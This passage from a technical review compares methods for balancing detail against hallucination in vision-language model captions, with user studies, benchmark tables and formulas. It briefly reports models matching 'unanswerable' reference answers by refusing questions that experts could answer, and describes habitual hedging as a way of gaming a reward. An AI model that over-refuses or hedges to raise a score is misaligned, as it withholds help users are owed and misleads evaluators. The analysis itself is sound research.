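To separate specificity from length, the study used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite COCO's human captions in two ways. The "verbose" version restates one caption in more words. The "composite" version combines the information in all five captions of the image. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the verbose version adds only phrases like "in the current situation", while the composite version adds that the girls are young, sit next to each other and use Nintendo Wii wheels.

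| Description | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own description | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
| Verbose | 34.2 |

The composite descriptions were still more specific than the verbose ones after a statistical correction for length. (The verbose captions may do worse than the originals partly because CLIP probably saw COCO's captions in its training.)

Thirty people then each compared 30 pairs of descriptions. They could see the image and were asked which description they would want if they couldn't. They clearly preferred the composite descriptions to verbose ones of matched length (p < 0.001), and also preferred them to the original captions.

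Raters often judge other qualities by length, so Kapur and colleagues warned participants in the instructions that a long description might contain less information than a short one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people value information over length when they pay attention to the difference, but it doesn't show that they would do so without the warning.

Specificity doesn't measure accuracy. In a test on 37 composite captions, changing one detail to a false one worsened the average rank from 17 to 31, but a false detail that happens to suit the picture could still improve a caption's rank. The measure therefore has to be read alongside a hallucination rate. CLIP also accepts only 77 tokens, too few for many of LLaVA's detailed captions.

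The effect of brevity also depends on how it is requested. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and their average rank improved by about two places. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit ranked about ten places worse than those from the concise prompt, even after accounting for length. The researchers suggest that the concise prompt lets the model select what to keep, while the limit may cut content arbitrarily.

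A length limit can also remove a useful hedge. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's ordinary description of a man with a hot dog mentions "a container or object that looks like a storage bin" in the background. The concise version has "a storage bin or container", and the 200-character version has only "a storage bin".

### What blind and low-vision readers valued

People who can't see the image have the most at stake. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 600 questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs. The answers came from paid expert describers and six models of the time.

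In a preliminary survey, eight blind or low-vision people compared the experts' long answers with short ones from crowd workers. They preferred the long answers 75 percent more often, but ranked short answers higher for questions about a single attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people then ranked and rated answers from the experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. Over the whole collection, the experts' answers averaged 41 words, GPT-4V's 73 and Gemini's 16. Every group ranked the experts' and GPT-4V's answers above Gemini's, often because they contained more information. But the blind and low-vision participants found Gemini's short answers more relevant. GPT-4V's answers described a shirt's surroundings when the question was only about its colour, and repeatedly pointed out that the participants' photographs were blurry.

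More worryingly, sighted people who could see the image rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from the other two sources, but blind and low-vision participants rated all three highly plausible, with an average of 0.84 out of 1. In interviews, the blind and low-vision participants said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and expressions of uncertainty made it seem less correct. They trusted Gemini's brief answers partly because Gemini rarely expressed doubt.

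An invented detail can make a description more convincing, and when a model hedges for good reason, readers can end up trusting a less careful model more. High ratings from people who can't check a description against the image are weak evidence of accuracy, but good evidence of what those people find useful.

Huh and colleagues also tested an instruction to decline when a question was unanswerable, for example because the photograph was too blurry. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions that way. These are the results for four of the models, with the third column calculated from the published refusal rates and precision:

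| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% → 51% | about 2% → 17% | 46% → 55% |
| LLaVA | 14% → 74% | about 2% → 20% | 43% → 61% |
| Qwen-VL | 42% → 84% | about 11% → 29% | 52% → 64% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% → 72% | about 4% → 40% | 25% → 41% |

GPT-4V already declined 82 percent of the unanswerable questions. The instruction raised that to 88 percent and left its accuracy at 68 percent.

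The gains in accuracy may overstate the benefit. The reference answer to many of these questions is the word "unanswerable", so a model can match it by refusing, without answering any question better. Expert describers answered 99 of the 230 questions marked unanswerable, so some of the "correct" refusals withheld an answer that a careful person could have given. However, the scoring counted a response as a refusal if any sentence in it admitted failure, even if another sentence offered a guess that a reader could still learn something from.

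### Ratings by other models

Neither Kapur and colleagues nor Huh and colleagues compared a model before and after training against hallucination. Most of the before-and-after ratings of helpfulness come from model judges, and some rose after training while others fell. In Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, for example, LLaVA-1.6's LLaVA-Bench score fell after training on RLHF-V's pairs and rose after training on VLFeedback's.

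*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tested a judge's overall rating as a training reward. It trained Qwen3-VL-32B to write long captions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In two versions, the reward was a single score from 0 to 10 that Gemini gave each caption, in one version with a reference caption and in the other without. In another version, Gemini listed the differences between the caption and the reference, checked each against the image and recorded the errors in both, including omissions. The reward depended on how the caption's errors compared with the reference's.

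With the single scores, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The loss of detail also appears on a separate captioning benchmark that scores nine kinds of detail:

| Reward | Average F1 | Counting objects | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 44.1 | 95.4 |
| Overall score, image only | 65.8 | 31.1 | 91.5 |
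| Overall score, with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 93.8 |
| Comparison of errors | 71.5 | 49.8 | 95.4 |

Model judges are better known for favouring long answers than short ones. Sun and colleagues had that problem with a learned reward, but MMHal-Bench's original judge probably favours short answers. A judge can evidently be biased in either direction, depending on whether extra text raises the score more than the extra errors lower it.

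One remedy is to include length in the analysis, as Kapur and colleagues did for their human raters. With $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the lengths of two models' descriptions, a simple version is

$$
\log\frac{P(A\text{ preferred})}{P(B\text{ preferred})} = a + \gamma\,(\ell_A-\ell_B)
$$

Here $\gamma$ is the judge's length bias, and $a$ is the preference that remains when the descriptions are equally long. Correcting for length can't reveal omissions the judge overlooked, such as the objects missing from RLAIF-V's long captions.

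Judges seem to overlook omissions. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 assessed the same captions, their counts of hallucinations had a rank correlation of 0.54, but their counts of missing facts only 0.33. When Gemini had no human reference caption to compare with, its average count of missing facts in one set of captions fell from 0.80 to 0.44 per caption, and its count of hallucinations from 1.52 to 0.97. Some of the difference could be false alarms that the reference prompted, but three human experts agreed with 87 percent of the roughly 300 labels they checked. So a judge that sees only the picture and the caption is a poor way to find out whether training has made a model say too little.

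### When caution helps the reader

Brevity helps when it removes padding or details irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks what colour a shirt is doesn't need to hear about the chair behind it. But if they ask what is in the room, leaving out the chair withholds information they asked for and benefits only the model's score.

Hedges are useful if the model uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 12 are wrong, and hedges 20 of them. If 8 of the hedged claims are wrong, a hedged claim has a 40 percent chance of being wrong and a plain one only 5 percent. If the model hedges at random, both kinds are wrong about 12 percent of the time, and the reader can't use "appears to be" to judge which claims to doubt. The CHAIR score would be the same in both cases.

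*ClaimDiff-RL* treats habitual hedging as a way of gaming the reward. Its judge counts a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim, and a separate penalty reduces the reward $R$:

$$
R' = R\,e^{-c\,\max(0,\;n-n_{\text{free}})}
$$

Here $n$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be", $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the judge's rule, the formula doesn't take into account how clear the picture is. A caption of a very unclear photograph could reach the allowance with justified doubts alone, and further training would then push the model toward claims it can't support.

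A hedge can also preserve detail that a vaguer word would lose. If a model is sure it sees a dog but less sure of the breed, "a dog, probably a Dalmatian" gives the reader the likely breed and a warning that it may be wrong. CHAIR counts both this phrase and "a dog" as one mention of a dog, so training on CHAIR does not reward the model for adding the breed.

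## Methods for setting the balance between detail and error

The right balance between detail and error depends on the user. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) give two examples. Someone with a visual impairment who uses a model to understand their surroundings may want few errors and a quick answer on a phone. Someone producing captions to train another model may accept more errors in exchange for more detail.

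Developers can set the balance between detail and error during training, inside the vision encoder, while the model writes, or after the text is complete. Some methods only move the model along its existing precision-recall curve, while others shift the curve.

Lee's stopping curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a rough baseline for judging other methods. On COCO, stopping early lowers the model's CHAIRi from 14.4 to 10.6 at a recall of 76, and to about 7.7 at a recall of 68. A method that only matches these figures does no better than stopping early.

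### Choosing among candidate sentences

Mañas and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and search for better sentences during generation:

1. The model samples $k$ candidates for the next sentence.
2. Two scorers rate the caption so far with each candidate added.
3. The program keeps the candidate with the best combined score, and repeats the process until the caption ends.

The combined score is

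$$
s = w\,r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}, \qquad r_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\text{nouns in the caption that match a detected object}}{\text{objects detected in the image}}
$$

The first scorer, $r_{\text{hal}}$, estimates how free of hallucination the text is. The researchers built it by training PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, on preference pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V, POVID and one other dataset. Training pushes its score toward 1 for chosen responses and toward 0 for rejected ones. The second scorer, $r_{\text{rec}}$, uses an object detector to list the objects in the image, and counts a noun as a match if its word vector is close enough to that of a detected object.

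The user sets the weight $w$ for each request. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 on $r_{\text{hal}}$ and 0.3 on $r_{\text{rec}}$, and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. The first has the higher weighted score when $w = 0.75$ (0.75 to 0.68), but the second does when $w = 0.5$ (0.65 to 0.60).

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 30 candidates per sentence:

| Setting | COCO CHAIRi | Object recall | Words | AMBER CHAIR | Cover |
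|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 15.1 | 81.3 | 90 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| $w = 1$ | 4.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| $w = 0.75$ | 4.8 | 76.8 | 96 | 3.2 | 56.7 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 5.3 | 78.6 | 98 | 4.4 | 60.8 |
| $w = 0.25$ | 7.7 | 81.6 | 105 | 6.5 | 63.8 |
| $w = 0$ | 24.2 | 85.2 | 109 | 14.8 | 64.3 |

This clearly improves the trade-off between recall and CHAIRi. At $w = 0.25$, the model names as many of the real COCO objects as before with half the CHAIRi, and the share of captions with an error falls from 49 to 33 percent. At $w = 1$, its recall is about 76 and its CHAIRi is 4.5, whereas stopping early at the same recall would give a CHAIRi of about 10.5.

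Setting $w$ between 1 and 0.25 then selects a point on the new curve, where each extra point of recall comes with an increase of about 0.6 points in CHAIRi. Below 0.25, the increase is about 4.5 points. On AMBER, lowering $w$ from 0.25 to 0 more than doubles CHAIR and adds only half a point of Cover, so even someone who wants a lot of detail has little reason to use $w = 0$. The recall scorer does not penalize invented objects and can count two nouns for the same detected object.

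PaliGemma and the detector also process the image, so the improvement doesn't mean that LLaVA itself is better at recognizing what the image contains. Search alone wasn't enough to produce the improvement, since CHAIRi was still 15.7 using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations, with 30 beams.

Searching for a more accurate caption takes several times longer than generating an ordinary one. On an A100 processor, an ordinary caption took 1.4 seconds, compared with 6.8 seconds for one with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds for one with 30. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 30 lowered CHAIRi at $w = 1$ from 5.8 to 4.5. Scoring every sentence is much more efficient than scoring only whole captions, since five candidates per sentence gave fewer hallucinations than picking the best of 30 complete captions.

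High precision can also come partly from vaguer wording. For a picture of an otter next to two frisbees, the ordinary caption calls the otter a brown bear. With $w = 1$, the caption identifies the otter correctly but calls the frisbees "two circular objects". With $w = 0$, it names both the otter and the frisbees but adds a boat that isn't there.

The gains are smaller on newer models, which already make fewer errors. At $w = 0.5$, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's CHAIRi fell from 5.8 to 4.8 with recall unchanged at 71.5, and SmolVLM-2's CHAIRi fell from 6.1 to 5.0 and its recall from 70.2 to 69.9. Mañas and colleagues also sampled these models at a lower temperature, which gives less varied candidates to choose from.

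### Deleting sentences below a threshold

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, use a signal from LLaVA-1.5-7B itself that takes less compute. They run the model on the same text with and without the image and subtract one set of internal activations from the other. A small classifier uses the difference to label each token accurate or inaccurate. The program then deletes every sentence in which the share of tokens labelled accurate is below a threshold $t$.

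The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 of the model's own captions, which three object detectors had checked. They also tried generating three candidates for each sentence and keeping the one with the best score before applying the threshold. The last column below shows the CHAIRi that LLaVA-1.5-7B would have if it stopped early at the same recall, estimated by linear interpolation between the points Lee reported.

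| Candidates | Threshold | Words | Object recall | CHAIRi | CHAIRi from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 77 | 73.8 | 9.9 | about 9.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 70 | 70.6 | 8.6 | about 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 63 | 66.3 | 7.1 | about 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 71 | 71.2 | 7.7 | about 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 65 | 68.2 | 6.4 | about 7.6 |

With one candidate, the classifier does no better than stopping earlier, so the threshold seems only to choose a point on the old curve. With three candidates it does about a point better, which could be a small shift in that curve. But the two studies used different COCO images, so a one-point difference isn't reliable.

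Surprisingly, a classifier with access to the image does no better than stopping early. One reason may be that it partly learned where in a caption errors occur. A version given the activations but not the image still beat always guessing "accurate", and Sun, Atarashi and colleagues suggest it had learned that later tokens are more often wrong. The program also deletes sentences only after the caption is complete, so a false sentence stays in the context while the model writes the next ones and can lead to more errors.

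The threshold is easy to adjust for each request. A high threshold suits a reader who wants a short caption with few errors. At $t = 0.8$ with one candidate, CHAIRi is 5.3, but recall is only 61.

### Changing values in the vision encoder

Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, intervene before the language model receives the image. In each layer of the vision encoder, every image patch collects information from the others. Attention weights set how much it takes from each patch, and "value" vectors hold the information. In the middle layers, attention concentrates on a few patches. Kim and colleagues found that the patches with the least attention still influence the result more than their weights alone would account for.

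Their method takes the quarter of patches that receive the least attention and, in those middle layers, replaces their value vectors with the average for the image. It needs no training and adds almost no time. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it lowered CHAIRi from 13.3 to 9.6, while F1 went from 74.2 to 74.1. The share of patches replaced works as a strength setting:

| Patches replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B CHAIRi | F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B CHAIRi | F1 |
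|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 74.2 | 7.6 | 75.5 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 74.0 | 7.4 | 75.2 |
| 25% | 9.6 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| 30% | 9.4 | 72.5 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 69.1 | 6.8 | 76.4 |

Kim and colleagues call this a favourable trade-off, but the unchanged F1 on LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence, since early stopping also barely changes that model's F1. They don't report recall separately, but since F1 didn't change, recall must have fallen if precision rose. Replacing 40 percent of the patches looks worse than stopping early, because F1 drops by 5 points.

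Other tests suggest that the method does more than make the model name fewer objects. Replacing a random quarter of the patches lowered CHAIRi only to 12.6, and replacing the quarter that received the most attention raised it to 18.1. When the researchers rescored the original captions with the method applied, the probability of hallucinated objects fell by about 14 percent and that of real objects by about 2 percent.

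The Qwen2.5-VL results look more like a shift of the curve, since CHAIRi fell while F1 rose slightly. But the changes are small, and the results for a third model, InternVL-2.5, hardly changed at the 25 percent setting. A developer who can't use a slower model might still want this method, but would need to measure recall before relying on it.

### Training with misleading text

*PerturboLLaVA*, which introduced HalFscore, also proposes a way to train a model to rely less on its language habits. Chen and colleagues add misleading text to ordinary training questions without changing the correct answers. In one example, the picture shows a dog on a motorcycle, and the question is who is sitting on the motorcycle. The added text says that motorcycles are designed for human riders. The correct answer is still a dog, so the model has to follow the picture to lower its loss.

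GPT-4o wrote such text for 160,000 questions from LLaVA-1.5's training data. The researchers tried three levels of guidance: a warning that the text is misleading, a request to look at the image, and no guidance. They also tried adding random, unrelated text.

| Training | HalFscore precision | HalFscore recall | CHAIRi | Captions with an error | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3 | 45.8 | 15.0 | 54.2% | 100 |
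| Misleading text, warning | 59.5 | 46.5 | 10.4 | 36.1% | 89 |
| Misleading text, request to look | 59.6 | 46.0 | 10.2 | 33.6% | 82 |
| Misleading text, no guidance | 59.7 | 46.1 | 10.6 | 32.3% | 78 |
| Random text | 57.1 | 45.6 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 99 |

With the warning, precision rises by 6 points and recall doesn't fall. This is good evidence of a shift, since stopping early can't raise precision without losing some detail. The COCO result alone would be less convincing, because the paper gives no object recall for it and the base model could reach a similar CHAIRi by stopping at a recall of about 76.

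Random text produced more than half of the gain in HalFscore precision but did not improve CHAIRi, which measures object errors. Some of the precision gain may therefore come from learning to ignore irrelevant text. Reducing object errors seems to require text that is plausible but wrong.

The level of guidance isn't a useful control for the balance between detail and error. Removing the warning shortened the captions and left fewer of them with an error, but it didn't improve CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image. It also lowered the score on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, from 68.9 to 66.5. The ordinary model scored 67.3, so the version with the warning is the better choice for most users.

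### Training on concise data

In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) test whether concise training data can teach a model to write shorter captions without losing information. They work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so they are evaluating their own method. They trained two models with the same two-billion-parameter design, changing only the data. One used the public MAmmoTH-VL collection and the other used a curated version of it.

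| Captions | Standard data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,449 | 993 |
| Precision | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Recall | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| Hallucinated mentions per caption | 2.45 | 1.98 |

The captions became 59 percent shorter and kept their coverage. To explain the fall in hallucinations, the researchers write the number per caption as $H = nr$, where $n$ is the length and $r$ the number of hallucinations per character. With $a$ for the curated model and $b$ for the other,

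$$
H_a - H_b = (n_a-n_b)\,r_b + n_a\,(r_a-r_b) = -1.46 + 0.99 = -0.47
$$

The first term, the effect of length, accounts for the whole improvement. Leavitt and colleagues say that the model hallucinates less because its responses are shorter, and that it is about as well grounded per character as the other model. But in their figures the hallucination rate doubles, from about 1.0 to 2.0 per thousand characters.

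Precision didn't fall, so the concise captions probably make more claims per line. If the hallucinated mentions are the claims that count against precision, the standard captions contain about 10.8 supported claims and the concise ones about 9.9, so most of the missing text was probably padding.

Training on the curated data makes captions much shorter with little change in precision or recall. This is useful to almost anyone, especially people who listen to descriptions through a screen reader. However, the judge saw only written references, not the images, which was also a weakness of MMHal-Bench's original judge.

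The shorter captions don't come from refusals either. The researchers counted no genuine refusals by the curated two-billion-parameter model on their standard tests, after a language model had checked the suspected cases.

A reader who wants the widest coverage might still choose a wordier model. Qwen3.5-2B, which writes out its reasoning, named 80 percent of the target objects in one captioning test, compared with 67 percent for the curated model. But only 80 percent of its captions had at least 70 percent of their claims supported, compared with 90 percent of the curated model's. The models differ in much more than length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of brevity.

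### Rewarding completeness and correctness

The F1-based reward of Nguyen and colleagues protects recall for a fixed list of COCO objects. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, apply a similar idea to a wider range of content, including charts and text in images. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B by reinforcement learning with two rewards:

- **Completeness:** Several large vision-language models write questions about each image, about ten on average. A judge model then tries to answer a sample of them from the caption alone, and the reward is the share it gets right.
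- **Correctness:** The program splits the caption into at most five statements. A judge model that sees the image rates how well each is supported, and the reward is the average rating.

The total reward is $R = \alpha R_{\text{comp}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{corr}}$. Tang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two rewards. The table gives scores for images from ChartQA (charts) and OCRBench (images with text). Completeness is again the share of questions that a judge can answer from the caption.

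| Reward | Charts, completeness | Charts, correctness | Text images, completeness | Text images, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered completeness by almost 10 points on images with text, similar to the loss of recall from a CHAIR-only reward. Rewarding both correctness and completeness raised all four scores, so the model did not trade one quality for the other. The main gain was in detail, as average completeness across all the tests rose from 50.1 to 52.8, while average correctness rose only from 70.2 to 70.6.

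A developer can in principle choose the balance by setting $\alpha$, but each new value requires another training run. Tang and colleagues set it to 0.05, which gives completeness only 5 percent of the weight under their formula. But they explain the choice by saying that hallucinations are rare, which suggests that they meant to give the small weight to correctness.

The second reading fits the results better. In the six-object example, a 5 percent weight on recall would give the one-name caption a reward of 0.94 and the six-name caption 0.79, so training would favour naming a single object. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to establish which reading is correct, because very different captions would earn high rewards under each.

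### Filtering claims with a guaranteed error rate

Claim filters work on the finished text. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, propose one that sets its threshold to meet a stated error limit:

1. A language model splits the response into single claims.
2. The vision-language model that wrote the response sees each claim with the image and answers whether it is true. The claim's score is $P(\text{Yes})/(P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No}))$.
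3. The researchers do this for 400 calibration images whose claims already have labels, and measure the error rate at every possible threshold.
4. They choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit with a safety margin, and delete every claim in new responses that scores below it.

For calibration response $k$ and threshold $\lambda$, the error rate is

$$
r_k(\lambda) = \frac{\text{false claims kept}}{\text{claims kept}}, \qquad \text{or } 0 \text{ if no claims are kept}
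$$

The threshold has to satisfy

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha
$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration images, $\alpha$ is the error limit and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 400 images and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 10 percent, the margin is 5.4 points, so the measured error rate must be at most 4.6 percent.

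But this margin covers only one threshold, and the researchers choose among as many as 20,000. A margin that holds for all of them at once is 12.4 points. With that margin, a user who sets the limit to 10 percent is formally guaranteed an error rate of at most 17 percent, although the actual rate may be lower.

The rule for empty responses matters even more, because a filter can meet any limit by deleting every claim. Suppose it empties four of ten descriptions, and 15 percent of the claims in the other six are false. If empty descriptions count as having no errors, the average error rate is 9 percent, which meets a 10 percent limit even though 15 percent of the remaining claims are false.

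Other filters limit the chance that a response contains any false claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes one such method, developed by Mohri and Hashimoto for text-only models. For each calibration response, the method finds the threshold that removes every false claim. With 400 responses and a 10 percent limit, it sorts these thresholds and uses the 361st. A new response of the same kind then has at least a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims. This guarantee is stricter, so the filter will usually delete more.

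Each filter deletes the claims with the lowest scores, including true ones about small or unclear objects, and never adds anything the model left out. How much detail survives depends on the model. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses CLIP to score the claims, reports that GPT-4o-mini needed far fewer deletions than the other models tested, because more of its claims were true to begin with.

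For a given set of scores, changing the error limit only moves the filter along a fixed curve of detail against error. Better scores can shift the curve, because the filter then deletes fewer true claims for each false one it deletes. Asking the model about its own claims is a promising way to get better scores. When Sun, Atarashi and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the objects in its own captions were in the image, it answered no for about 10 percent of them, and the object detectors mostly agreed. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that scoring claims this way leaves fewer responses empty after filtering than scoring them with CLIP.

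The guarantee applies only to images like those used for calibration, so a threshold set on COCO photographs carries no guarantee for X-rays. It also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used labels from GPT-5.4 for two of the three kinds of image they tested, and a human reviewer disagreed with 14 percent of the labels checked.

A strict filter suits a reader who would rather get no description than a false one. It is a poor choice for someone who needs to know everything the image might show, such as a doctor looking for a small fracture. For that reader, it may be better to keep the low-scoring claims, mark them as uncertain, and apply the error limit only to the rest.
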